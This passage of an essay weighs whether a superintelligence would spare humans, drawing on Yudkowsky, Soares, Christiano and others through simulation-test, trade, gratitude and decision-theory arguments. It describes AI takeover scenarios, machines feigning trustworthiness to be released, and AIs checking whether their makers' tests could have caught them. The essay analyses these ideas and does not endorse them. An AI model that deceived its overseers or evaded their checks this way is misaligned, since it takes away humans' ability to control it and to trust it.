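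A commenter asked how likely it is that happy, undisturbed humans are the best possible arrangement of matter for producing novelty. A superintelligence might learn more from people it forced to be creative, from a species engineered to be complex and obedient, or from machines designed to behave chaotically. The author replied that interference contaminates the data, much as training a language model on another model's output does. That is a good reason to leave some people alone, but a superintelligence could keep a small undisturbed group and experiment on everyone else, as a medical researcher does with a control group.

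Patel raised the same problem with Musk. When Musk said that humans are more interesting than rocks, Patel answered that they are not as interesting as whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that wiping out humanity would bring only a minuscule increase in the number of identical robots and lose all the information associated with humans. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, points out that if the AI cares about variety, it can make the robots different from one another. He adds that "Where will humanity go?" is easiest to answer if the answer is nowhere, so an AI that only wanted to understand the universe might prefer a universe with less to understand.

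Musk compares humanity with rocks or a dead universe, and humanity is clearly more interesting than either. But a machine that maximized interest would compare humanity with the best alternative. Suppose it rates a lifeless Earth at 1, Earth as it is at 100, and an Earth redesigned to satisfy its own curiosity at 5,000. It would redesign the planet, even though it prefers Earth as it is to a lifeless one.

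People who survived the redesign might not enjoy it. Historians get more material from wars and revolutions than from quiet centuries, and a machine with similar tastes might cause more wars. Musk's picture of chimpanzees in a reserve doesn't offer people much either. When Patel asked whether that was the best humans could hope for, Musk said he thought Grok would care about expanding human civilization and that he would remind it who its "daddy" was. His answer relied on Grok's loyalty to its makers, which is a different value from curiosity.

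Some people would not mind if something more advanced replaced humanity. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who asks whether it would be so bad if AIs killed everyone, given that humans succeeded earlier species. They also quote a report that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favoring humans over digital life. If Sutton and Page are right, a superintelligence might do good by replacing humans with more complex minds, though this would still be a disaster for the people it killed.

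Yudkowsky and Soares say they too would like humanity to build minds greater than its own one day, but they deny that complexity is enough to make such a future good. In a parable by Soares, one engineer who values complexity is reassured by the thought that an AI's values will not be simple. The AI then kills everyone, takes apart the stars and fills galaxies with puppet shows. No two puppets ever say the same thing, so the shows are complex in the technical sense, but nobody is watching, and neither the puppets nor the AI feel anything. The parable describes a universe that would satisfy a machine that valued only complexity but that hardly anyone would want. It doesn't show that this outcome is likely.

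Defenders of curiosity can reply that a machine could stay curious forever because the world is too rich to exhaust. The limit on compression progress applies to a fixed set of observations, and people keep producing new ones. Even a machine that understood the biology of the human brain perfectly would not have read next year's novels. *Formal Theory of Fun and Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2010) describes an agent that never stops generating new and surprising data, because it invents more complex behavior as the old patterns become boring.

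The reply answers the claim that a curious superintelligence would run out of things to learn, but it doesn't show that the machine would keep learning from humans. Schmidhuber's agent drops a subject when another would bring it more progress for the same effort, and a richer universe offers more alternatives. Mathematics alone may be inexhaustible, as Goertzel's reader suggested with the example of pi, and a machine could study it even if no people were alive. An endlessly curious superintelligence would have a reason to keep people only as long as they remained one of its better sources of new patterns, or as long as keeping them took few resources and it had no better use for their planet.

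## Whether a superintelligence would preserve biological life

A curious superintelligence would keep people alive for what it could learn from them. It might also preserve living things for other purposes, such as a stable climate or trade. In each case life is a means, so the reason to preserve it disappears once the machine can get the same thing with fewer resources. A machine that valued life for its own sake would still have a reason to protect it even then.

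### Living things as a cooling system

The British scientist James Lovelock thought that intelligent machines would need living things to keep Earth cool. He was famous for the Gaia hypothesis that life and its surroundings together keep the planet habitable. In his 2019 book *Novacene*, he predicted that cyborgs, his name for machines descended from today's AI, would become millions of times more intelligent than people. Lovelock (2020), in *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, told readers not to fear them, because they would need "the whole organic world" to regulate the climate.

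Living things cool the planet partly by taking carbon dioxide out of the air. Lovelock, in *Gaia's Fever*, gives the example of chalk cliffs, which are made of the shells of tiny sea creatures and hold carbon that would otherwise trap heat. Trees also cool themselves by evaporating water, as he explained to the NZ Herald. He thought not even silicon-based intelligence could last on an ocean planet with an average temperature above 47°C. Water vapor from the seas would trap more heat, and Earth would end up like Venus. The average is now about 15°C, and he thought it very unlikely to get near 47°C in the imaginable future. He worried more that an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption would stop life from cooling a planet that was already warm.

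Lovelock claims only that the machines would need living things "initially at least". *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* (Powell, 2019) reports his suggestion that they might cover large areas of the Earth with mirrors to reflect sunlight. Later they might replace plants with silicon equivalents, such as trees that bear batteries instead of fruit. Oxygen levels would then plummet, and "eventually, organic Gaia will probably die". A machine that moved its computers into space would not need a cool Earth.

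While a superintelligence needed living things to keep the planet cool, that need would protect plankton and forests better than people. In the Science Focus interview *James Lovelock*, Lovelock said that the function humans fulfill is "more on the intelligence level than the metabolic level", but his cyborgs would have plenty of intelligence of their own. He also blamed fossil fuels for about half of the present rise in carbon dioxide, so a machine whose only goal was a cool planet might prefer fewer people.

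### Keeping the option open

Extinction is permanent, so a superintelligence that did not yet know what living things were good for might keep them in case they proved useful. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". A commenter on Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) compares humanity to an inherited work of art that costs a dollar a year to store. A 1% chance that somebody will eventually pay $10,000 for it would be worth $100, enough to store it for a century.

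The owner of an original has to keep it, because a photograph would not sell for as much. But a superintelligence might be satisfied with stored genomes and brain scans, which would need far less energy and space than living things. Yudkowsky himself sometimes mentions that an AI might store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later. Living people would therefore no longer have option value once the superintelligence trusted its copies.

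### Trade

People might hope to pay for their land and sunlight by working. According to the law of comparative advantage, which economists owe to David Ricardo, two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

| Country | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
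|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Both countries save time, even though Freedonia is faster at both jobs.

Yudkowsky points out that the calculation assumes both countries continue to exist. Horses could still pull carts after people had cars, but their work was not always worth the hay they ate, and people slaughtered some of them for glue. Suppose people's work is worth 1 unit a day to a superintelligence, which could get 1,000 units a day from the land and sunlight that keep them alive. It would gain more by taking the land and sunlight than by trading with people on any terms.

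Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, adds that a capable enough machine could take people apart and use their atoms to build better trading partners. He thinks one big reason people haven't done this to cows is that they can't yet turn a cow's parts into anything more useful than a cow. Trade would therefore protect people mainly early on, when a machine had few robots and still needed people for physical work. In *Its Favorite Things*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim more generally that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

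### The chance of being in a test

In a comment on Soares's essay, Christiano suggests a stranger reason why a superintelligence might spare humans. Humans who kept control of their AI could simulate worlds in which an AI wrongly believes it has defeated humanity, and then offer resources to the AIs that behave kindly. An AI that really had defeated humanity could not be certain it was outside such a simulation, so it might behave kindly too.

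Suppose the machine thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that it is in a test, and that if it is, sparing people would earn it a reward equal to a thousandth of its resources. The expected reward is then a billionth of its resources. Christiano guesses that killing people would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth, so on these invented odds it would do at least as well by sparing them.

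The argument requires someone to run the simulated tests and reward AIs that spare people, so humans, or others who care about humans, must keep a great deal of power somewhere. A machine would lose this reason to spare people if it found convincing evidence that its world was real, or if it thought other simulators were just as likely to reward the opposite behavior. Soares and Yudkowsky reject arguments of this kind, and Christiano complains that they have never given a plausible case for doing so. If the argument works, it could protect people's freedom as well as their survival, because the testers could choose to reward only AIs that let people live freely.

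### Caring about sentient life

Soares notes that many horses are alive today, long after they stopped being economically useful, because some people like having them around. A superintelligence that cared about living things in this way would have a reason to preserve them even if they were of no use to it.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, thinks AI companies should aspire to build an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically", meaning beings that can feel (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview*, 2025). He suspects this would be easier than building one that cares only about humans, because the AI will itself be sentient. He cites human empathy for animals, which he thinks arises because people model others with the same brain circuits they use to model themselves.

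Sutskever is proposing what to build and predicting how hard it would be. He says that care for sentient life "needs to be achieved", not that a superintelligence will develop it whatever its makers do. Both the proposal and the prediction are compatible with the orthogonality thesis. The prediction also depends on two claims that he does not defend at any length, that the AI will be sentient and that it will model humans with the circuits it uses to model itself. Even if both are true, the AI could model humans without caring about them, a gap that Railton's argument also has.

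Care for sentient life would not directly protect most living things, since trees and bacteria presumably feel nothing. It might not protect humans much either. Patel objected that most sentient beings will eventually be AIs, perhaps quadrillions of them, and Sutskever admitted that sentience may not be the best criterion. He added that limiting the power of the strongest systems would help, because people might not like what a very powerful machine did if it cared single-mindedly for sentient life.

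If there were a quadrillion sentient AIs, eight billion humans would make up about eight millionths of all sentient beings. An AI that divided the Sun's energy equally among all these beings would still leave humans thousands of times the energy that now reaches Earth. An AI that wanted as much happiness as possible might instead give the energy to digital minds that needed less of it than humans do.

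### What it would cost to spare Earth

A superintelligence that wanted energy might surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson shell after the physicist Freeman Dyson. Earth would freeze unless the machine left a gap for it. To find the smallest possible cost of the gap, divide the area of Earth's disk by the area of a sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance:

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² = (6.37 million meters / 299 billion meters)² ≈ 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>

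A superintelligence that left Earth its sunlight would give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. Some people who favor rapid AI progress conclude that superintelligences will leave Earth alone, because the Solar System has so many other resources. Yudkowsky answers that the same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and that Arnault will not send someone $77 just because he can afford it.

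One commenter objected that Arnault has given away about $100 million. But he gave it to causes he chose, and Yudkowsky says that his comparison covers only agents with no interest in the goal. He is right about such agents, because a machine that gets nothing it wants from leaving a gap does slightly better by closing it, however large the Solar System is. If the machine does care about people, it could spare the energy their bodies need even in a much smaller Solar System. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

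Christiano thinks that pollution and heat from very fast industrial growth are a more plausible threat to people than a Dyson shell that blocks sunlight. He guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay a superintelligence by about a month, which would barely reduce the resources it could eventually reach. Soares thinks that people who have built one superintelligence might build a rival to it, and that killing them would be easier than watching them all. Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, replies that assigning several superintelligent police to every human would take much less than a trillionth of the machine's resources.

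These low estimates apply to a machine that has already taken power. Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover is a war between AI systems, in which a lead of a few days could decide which system gets most of the resources. He also thinks that a weaker AI might kill a great many people while taking power, for example by carrying out threats. A machine in either position might care slightly about people and still not spare them if doing so would put it at a disadvantage.

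### Whether it would care even slightly

If a superintelligence really would give up so little by sparing humans, even a very weak preference about them would affect its decision more than the resources it could gain by killing them. Christiano therefore argues that the dispute should be about whether an AI would have such a preference. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people willingly spend more on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods they don't believe in.

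Christiano argues in the comments on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023) that an AI might be kind, meaning that it would care at least a little about whether weak beings that already exist get what they want. Humans, the only minds of their kind that anyone has observed, have some of this kindness, even toward animals that can do nothing for them. AI systems learn from human writing, and their developers reward them for treating people well. Preferences seem to form messily in both humans and AI systems, so Christiano thinks it would be rash to be nearly certain that an AI will have no such kindness.

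Yudkowsky thinks humans became kind through a series of accidents. In Christiano's summary, these include the need to trade favors, the use of empathy to predict other people, and certain religious beliefs. Christiano reads Yudkowsky as giving evolved aliens perhaps a 5% chance of being nice and AIs trained by present methods almost none. Christiano replies that kindness looks less like an accident if it has many separate causes. He argues that different influences would shape aliens or AIs, and that some of these would probably encourage kindness too.

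Christiano finds one counterargument more persuasive. Evolution shaped human kindness while humans were fairly unintelligent, but developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable, so training could remove its kindness. He thinks this would happen only if kindness made the AI do worse in training, which might be the case if developers reward it for winning by any means.

The human example is evidence against near-certainty that AIs will be indifferent, but it can't show how likely kindness is in a machine produced by a different process. All the figures in this exchange are personal judgments. Even Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. In the discussion of Soares's earlier essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt first gave a 50% chance that a takeover by a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people. He later lowered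 this to perhaps 20%, with a 40% chance that it would kill more than half.

An AI that picked up a trace of kindness from people could also pick up a trace of cruelty. One commenter asked why a machine with a tiny wish to protect weak beings would not have an equally tiny wish to watch its enemies suffer, and said he might prefer death to whatever the mixture produced. Christiano accepted that an AI might have preferences that conflict with human survival, and was arguing only against the prediction that it would be indifferent to people and kill them for their atoms.

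### What a slight concern would preserve

A small preference for preserving people can be strong enough to save them and still not save them in the form they would want. Suppose a machine counts the preservation of humanity as worth ten parts in ten billion of its resources, and treats a collection of running digital copies as humanity preserved. The cost of the copies is made up, and all the figures are in ten-billionths of the machine's resources:

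| Plan | Cost | Value to the machine | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use everything and keep nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave Earth its sunlight | 4.5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Scan everyone, run the copies and use Earth | 0.001 | 10 | 9.999 |

The machine ranks keeping the copies first, leaving Earth alone second and keeping nobody last. If it counted the copies as only half as good as living people, their value would fall to 5 and it would spare Earth instead. The fact that sparing Earth takes little sunlight therefore doesn't settle what happens to people, because the machine will look for whatever satisfies its concern with the fewest resources.

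Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also in the supplement to their book. They imagine an AI that spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want", and list ways this could go wrong. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes. It might also turn everyone into software and then leave them alone, so that the first person to master the simulated world became its permanent dictator.

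They add that an AI's preference for humans would interact with its other preferences. An AI that liked people might prefer them altered in some ways, and would have the power to alter them. They conclude that caring about humans in the right way is "a small, narrow target".

Christiano thinks this makes ordinary kindness sound much harder than it is. Most people who found that a weaker species hated their help would try something else. They could respect its independence without first solving the philosophical problem of what it would want if it could reflect perfectly. Another participant suggested that a helper who was afraid of doing harm could leave the species alone.

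Yudkowsky and Soares show that caring a little is not enough to guarantee a good outcome. They have not shown that most kinds of slight concern would end badly, because they list possible disasters without establishing how likely any of them is. Christiano's reply shows that one familiar kind of concern would avoid many of these disasters, but he would need a further argument that an AI is likely to acquire that kind. During the exchange, Soares came to take somewhat more seriously the possibility that an AI with unplanned values would keep existing humans alive but warp them.

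### Conservation as a test case

People already decide the fate of many weaker species, and even conservationists kill some animals to protect others. On some remote islands, they poison rats to save the seabirds that nest there. A superintelligence that valued Earth's living things in general could treat humans the same way, since humans have driven many other species to extinction.

In 1987 conservationists caught the last wild California condor to breed the species in captivity. The program saved the condor, but for several years none lived in the wild. A superintelligence that wanted to preserve humanity could likewise keep a healthy breeding population in captivity. Lovelock thought cyborg scientists might well exhibit live humans, much as Kew Gardens in London exhibits plants.

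It is also possible to care about individuals without caring whether their species survives. A commenter on Soares's essay said he loathed factory farming and would spend a large part of his resources to end it. He liked chickens and wished them well, but he would not mind a future without them. A superintelligence with the same attitude to people might treat everyone now alive gently but see no reason for another generation.

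Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that even conservationists who want to leave nature alone might, given the chance, edit out mosquitoes that kill children and parasites that cause agony. Most people would call this an improvement. A machine might remove people's aggression, their religions or their wish to have children with equal confidence that it was improving humanity.

Unlike condors and chickens, people can explain what they want and object to a plan. This gives a machine that cares about human choices an easy way to avoid the worst mistakes, as Christiano says. But Soares worries about giving people power before they have the wisdom to use it, such as a teenager who could permanently commit himself to a foolish philosophy. A machine could let him live as he chose either by granting his request or by refusing it to keep his later choices open.

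## Whether a superintelligence would be grateful to its makers

Humans have a claim on a superintelligence that condors and chickens lack, because they built it. A machine grateful for this would have a reason to treat its makers well even after they stopped being useful or interesting to it. The critic claims that any sufficiently intelligent mind would be grateful to whoever made it, or at least act as if it were.

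### What gratitude requires

People use the word "grateful" in two ways. A bride may be grateful *that* it did not rain on her wedding day, and a man may be grateful *to* the stranger who pulled him from a river. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gratitude*, philosophers increasingly agree that the bride is simply glad, and that gratitude proper is a response to someone who has done you good.

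A paperclip maximizer could be glad, in whatever sense it can be glad of anything, that people built it, because otherwise there would be far fewer paperclips. Gratitude, unlike gladness, involves wishing the benefactor well and being especially reluctant to harm them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a businessman whose honest success is driving his competitors out of business. He discovers that one of them made a great sacrifice for him years ago. If he is grateful, he will go out of his way to spare her, perhaps by not selling in her region. People who hope for a grateful superintelligence hope it would treat its makers in a similar way.

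To be grateful, a person who returns a favor has to do it for the benefactor's sake. Nearly all philosophers agree that someone who returns a favor only to keep the favors coming is not grateful. A machine that looked after its makers only while it needed them would not be grateful either.

Most philosophers think that you owe gratitude only to someone who helped you intentionally, and some add that she must have been trying to benefit *you*. If a burglar breaks into your house and scares off a murderer he hadn't noticed, you can be glad he came, but you don't owe him thanks. The benefactor may have other motives too, since nearly everybody does. But if she helped you in order to demand something in return, some philosophers would say that her help was a loan and doesn't call for gratitude.

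### Built for profit

A company that builds an AI to sell its services wants the machine to exist and to work well, but for the benefit of customers and shareholders. A farmer wants his pigs to be healthy, too, but few people would say a pig owes him thanks for breeding it for meat. If gratitude requires an intention to benefit the recipient, a machine built purely for profit owes its builders no gratitude for building it.

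Psychological research also suggests that a commercial relationship is a poor setting for gratitude. Simão and Seibt (2014), in *Gratitude Depends on the Relational Model of Communal Sharing*, asked people to imagine a favor from a new acquaintance or to recall a large benefit they had received. The more they saw the relationship as communal, like that of a close family, the more grateful they felt. In the new-acquaintance study, no other way of seeing the relationship predicted gratitude.

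Some engineers may wish their machine well for its own sake, and they have a better claim to its gratitude. *Gratitude's Fitting Growth* argues that gratitude can rightly increase when someone's benevolent hopes lead to good results that she neither foresaw nor intended. Suppose a teacher encourages a shy pupil, hoping only that he will find some work he enjoys, and he goes on to win a Nobel Prize. He may owe her more thanks than he did when he left school. A superintelligence might similarly owe a great deal to an engineer who hoped it would have a good existence, if it turned out to have a far better one than she could have imagined.

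This argument applies only to the engineer. We owe gratitude to particular people for particular acts, and a patient saved by a surgeon owes none to the surgeon's neighbors. Most of the eight billion people alive have no part in building AI. Many have written something that an AI learns from, but hardly any wrote it to help a machine.

It is also unclear whether creating someone benefits them. Some philosophers argue that benefiting a person means making her better off than she was before, and before her parents conceived her there was nobody to make better off. On this view children owe their parents nothing for bringing them into existence, though they may owe them a lot for the care that followed. One possible reply is that a good life is good for the person who has it, whatever came before. But a paperclip maximizer doesn't want a good life, and it values its own existence only because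 it makes paperclips.

If a machine does judge its makers by their motives, it might resent them. *Gratitude for What We Are Owed* (Segal, 2025) cites the philosopher P. F. Strawson's view that gratitude responds to good will and resentment to ill will. A machine that thanked the engineer who wished it well might resent a company that had worked it without rest and deleted its predecessors. Even gratitude that a benefactor has earned can lapse, for instance if the benefactor uses the old favor to make the recipient feel guilty. Musk's plan to remind Grok who its "daddy" is could have that effect.

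These conditions concern when a mind *ought* to be grateful. A superintelligence might agree that it owed people thanks and still feel no inclination to repay them, like the professor of ethics who understands morality and robs her friends.

### Why people feel grateful

The biologist Robert Trivers offered an evolutionary explanation of gratitude in 1971. Natural selection can favor animals that help non-relatives, provided the others return the help later, but some may accept help and give none. Trivers argued that several human emotions keep this exchange going. Gratitude moves people to repay those who helped them, and anger moves them to punish cheats or stop helping them.

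This would explain much of what philosophers have noticed about gratitude. *What is gratitude research missing?* reviews early experiments in which people imagined receiving favors. They expected to feel more grateful if the benefactor meant to help, if she gave up more to do it and if the help was worth more to them. Someone who helps you on purpose and gives something up to do it is worth keeping as a friend, because she will probably help you again, whereas someone who helped by accident may not.

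Economists and biologists often model such exchanges as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the machine and its makers each decide whether to help the other or cheat. The machine gets these payoffs, and at first its makers' payoffs mirror them:

| | Makers help | Makers cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Machine helps | R = 3 | 0 |
| Machine cheats | T = 5 | P = 1 |

If they play only once, the machine does better by cheating, whatever its makers do. This can change if they play repeatedly. Game Theory 101's *Grim Trigger in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a player who cooperates until the other player cheats, and never again after that. Suppose the makers play this way. Let the discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, be what a point in the next round is worth to the machine now. It is lower if the machine is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round.

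If the machine always helps, it gets 3 points every round, which are worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. If it cheats, it gets 5 points once and 1 point in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Helping is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

A machine that values the next round at least half as much as this one will therefore keep helping, even if it feels no gratitude.

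Suppose the machine builds enough robots to earn 3.5 points a round without human help. Its P rises from 1 to 3.5, and the required discount factor δ becomes (5 − 3)/(5 − 3.5), or about 1.33. Since δ cannot be more than 1, the machine will cheat however patient it is. Its makers can no longer punish it by refusing to help, because it earns more alone than the 3 points a round it earned by cooperating.

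Greater patience would extend cooperation only up to that point. A machine with a discount factor of 0.99 would cooperate until it could earn about 2.98 points alone, and by then human help would be worth almost nothing to it.

Cooperation could also end earlier. As Game Theory 101 notes, players who know the number of rounds have no reason to cooperate in any of them. If both sides knew the date when the machine would stop needing people, it would have nothing to lose by cheating in the last round before it. Its makers would expect this and cheat too, which would remove the reason to cooperate in the round before that, and so on back to the start. If nobody knew the date, the machine could keep cooperating as long as it believed, in each round, that it had at least an even chance of still needing people in the next.

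A critic can point out that people often stay grateful when they have nothing left to gain. They visit old teachers in nursing homes and tend their parents' graves. They can do this because evolution gave them a feeling of gratitude, not just an ability to calculate its benefits. If training gave a machine a similar feeling, that feeling might also last. But a machine that cooperated only because it calculated that it would benefit would have no such feeling to keep it cooperating once the benefit ended, and a more intelligent machine would calculate the benefit more accurately.

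### A letter to the machine

Some writers have looked for reasons to spare humanity that would persuade a machine with no feelings for its makers. Chakrabarti (2025) collects many of them in *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to future AIs posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. It is a revision of a 2023 letter by James Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller, and Chakrabarti hopes AIs will find it in their training data. He assumes they will neither love nor hate humans, so he mostly appeals to their interests.

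In one of his arguments, Chakrabarti suggests that by sparing humanity a superintelligence could help to establish a norm that agents do not eliminate their creators. A superintelligence that spread across space would have to send out other agents, and it could not supervise them closely because no signal travels faster than light. Some might develop goals of their own and turn on it. Its creations might follow the norm in the hope that their own creations would do the same.

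Sparing people could take so few resources that the norm would not have to be very effective. Suppose sparing them takes a billionth of the machine's resources, and the machine would lose half its resources in a rebellion. Sparing people then leaves the machine with more resources on average if it lowers the chance of a rebellion by more than two in a billion.

It is harder to explain why treating humans well would make a superintelligence any less likely to be destroyed by an agent it created. A distant agent that could gain by destroying its creator would face the same choice its creator once faced, and the creator's good treatment of humans would not change what the agent stood to gain. The agent might follow the example if it expected others to punish those who broke the norm, or if it reasoned so much like its creator that the two would probably choose alike. But a superintelligence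 might find it easier to build agents that reliably shared its goals than to rely on its example. Chakrabarti acknowledges in a note that his ideas about norms come from short-lived creatures that live close together and think alike, and that these ideas probably won't apply to an AI without significant changes.

The norm might also fail to protect what an AI cares about. Chakrabarti asks the AI not to kill or enslave humans, make them suffer more, or ruin the conditions they need to live, but he doesn't ask it to leave them in charge. An AI that took control of the future and kept its makers safe on Earth would set a precedent for its own creations to take control from it and keep it safe somewhere. A machine that wanted to survive might be content with that, but a paperclip maximizer wouldn't be, because it would lose the resources it needs to make paperclips.

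Chakrabarti also tells the AI that it may be in more danger than it thinks. Its makers might have hidden something in its mind that will harm it if it attacks them. They might be pretending to be careless to draw it into a reckless attack, as armies have done by feigning retreat. Another AI that cares about humans might be hiding from it. It might also one day meet aliens who would distrust a machine that had wiped out its creators. Like the arguments about trade and simulations, these give the machine a reason to be careful while it is uncertain. They lose force as it learns more, and a superintelligence would presumably be good at finding hidden code and rivals. The aliens are harder to rule out, but nobody knows what they would want, and some might prefer to deal with a machine that had no people to protect.

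Chakrabarti comes closest to asking for gratitude when he tells the AI that it is humanity's "mind children" because it learned from human culture. But he adds in a note that being someone's offspring might not bring any moral obligation.

### The hitchhiker

Another argument compares the machine with a stranded traveler in an example from Derek Parfit. A man's car has broken down in the desert at night, and the only other driver will take him home for a large reward. He has no money with him, so he can only promise to pay when they arrive. He is entirely selfish, and once he is home he will have no reason to keep his promise. Because he is also unable to lie convincingly, the driver can see that he won't pay and leaves him there, but would have taken him home if he were someone who really would pay.

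An AI's makers are in a position like the driver's. They can leave the machine switched off, and they would if they could see that it was going to kill them. So a machine that would treat them well is more likely to be switched on, and it might keep this implicit bargain afterwards even though nobody could force it to.

A superintelligence might have no reason to keep the bargain once it was free. On causal decision theory, the standard view, you should consider only what your choice will cause, so the man should not pay once he is home. Yudkowsky and Soares have proposed a rival, functional decision theory, on which you should choose as if you were setting the result of your decision method everywhere it is used, including in other people's predictions of you. On this theory he should pay, because the driver's prediction depended on how the man makes such decisions.

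*On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee's report for a philosophy journal on a paper defending functional decision theory, argues that the theory is wrong. Anthony DiGiovanni, in a comment on *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions*, accepts that an agent may benefit from committing to a bargain while the commitment can still affect what others predict. He denies that the agent should therefore act the same way when its choice can't affect predictions and would leave it worse off. Before its release, a machine that followed causal decision theory might still commit itself to treating people well, if it thought they could tell that it had done so.

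The makers might be able to tell whether a superintelligence would betray them without understanding the whole machine or predicting most of what it would do. Similarly, the predictor Soares imagines in *Notes on can you control the past* can't work out what picture you will draw but easily works out which of two simple options you will choose.

Even so, Soares thinks that functional decision theory gives people no protection. An agent that follows it cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants. It would cheat a rock with the word "cooperate" painted on it, because the rock will do the same thing regardless. People who switch on an AI because they feel hopeful about it, or because a competitor is about to release one, are in much the same position, since they would switch it on whether or not it was going to cooperate.

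Suppose the makers ask for a share *s* of everything the machine will ever control, and would certainly release a machine that was going to keep the bargain. That machine would end up with 1 − *s*. A machine that was going to break the bargain would end up with everything if released, but there is a chance *p* that its makers would notice and keep it switched off, so it can expect 1 − *p*. Keeping the bargain is therefore better for the machine only if *p* is greater than *s*.

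If people ask for half the universe, they need a better than even chance of spotting a traitor. But if they ask only for Earth's tiny share of the Sun's output, even a very small chance seems enough.

Soares answers that the machine can find out whether its makers would have noticed its plans. Once free, it can study how they tested it and see that they looked in the wrong place. He considers someone who asks for a single star system, which he puts at about 10<sup>−24</sup> of the resources within reach. To be sure enough to refuse, the machine would need about as much evidence as it takes to rule out a fair coin landing heads 80 times in a row. Soares thinks a superintelligence could get that much evidence about a fact as simple as whether people had understood its plans.

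The machine would also have a strong incentive to seem trustworthy. A machine that meant to keep the bargain would want people to be able to see this, but one that only pretended to would gain even more, because it could keep everything once released. People who cannot tell the two apart will release both.

Soares adds that people who could read a machine's mind well enough to enforce the bargain would not need it, because they could use the same knowledge to build an AI that cared about them. This does not seem to follow, since a bank can check whether a borrower is honest without knowing how to make anyone honest. The makers could keep rejecting machines until they found a kind one, but only if their methods sometimes produced kind machines. His argument that the bargain fails still looks right for people who cannot read the machine's intentions at all.

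### Parents and children

People don't usually love their parents just for having conceived them, which weakens the suggestion that AIs, as humanity's children, might look after humans as grown children look after elderly parents. Many adopted children, for example, are devoted to the parents who raised them and have no wish to meet their biological parents. Children are also born disposed to become attached to whoever feeds and holds them, because of a long evolutionary history that machines do not share.

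The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has compared AI to a cute tiger cub. He says you should worry unless you can be very sure that it won't want to kill you when it grows up. A tiger cub that people have fed by hand for a year may still not feel towards them as a child feels towards a parent.

*‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Hinton, speaking at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, argued that AI companies should give their systems "maternal instincts", making AI the parent rather than the child. Hinton expects any intelligent AI with goals to try to stay alive and gain more control. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that he doesn't think people can keep such machines permanently subservient. "If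 it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

His proposal doesn't rely on gratitude. A mother doesn't look after her newborn to repay a debt, since the baby has done nothing for her. If engineers could give a machine this kind of love, it could last after people had nothing left to offer, which is when cooperation fails in the repeated game.

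But Hinton is asking companies to instill an attitude, and he gives no reason to think that a machine would develop it by becoming more intelligent. Human mothers have it because natural selection favored animals that cared for their young, who carried their genes, and not because they reasoned their way to it. An AI has no such relationship to people, so its makers would have to find another way to produce the attitude. Like Sutskever's proposal to build an AI that cares about sentient life, Hinton's is compatible with the orthogonality thesis.

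A baby's control over its mother is also limited. It can make her get up at three in the morning, but she decides what it eats, where it lives and which medicines it takes. She expects it to grow up and make these decisions itself. Humans would not outgrow a superintelligence's care, so even a devoted superintelligence might keep making these decisions for them forever.

### How humans regard what made them

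Humans have already had the chance to be grateful to the process that made them, natural selection. It gave them eyes, intelligence and the capacity for love. In a loose sense, its "goal" was for them to leave as many descendants as possible, and they have understood this fairly well since Darwin. Yet few people who learn about evolution decide to have more children out of gratitude to it, and many use contraception.

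The comparison with natural selection is less damaging to the critics than it seems, because natural selection is not an agent and never had good intentions toward anyone. On the usual view of gratitude, people can be glad that they evolved, but they have nobody to thank for it. The philosopher Karen Bardsley disagrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks people can properly be grateful to nature if it has given them benefits they did not deserve, and if these did not come from some accidental or regrettable feature of it. Even if she is right, having more children would be an odd way to thank natural selection. The people who work at AI companies, by contrast, do have intentions, and some of these may be kind.

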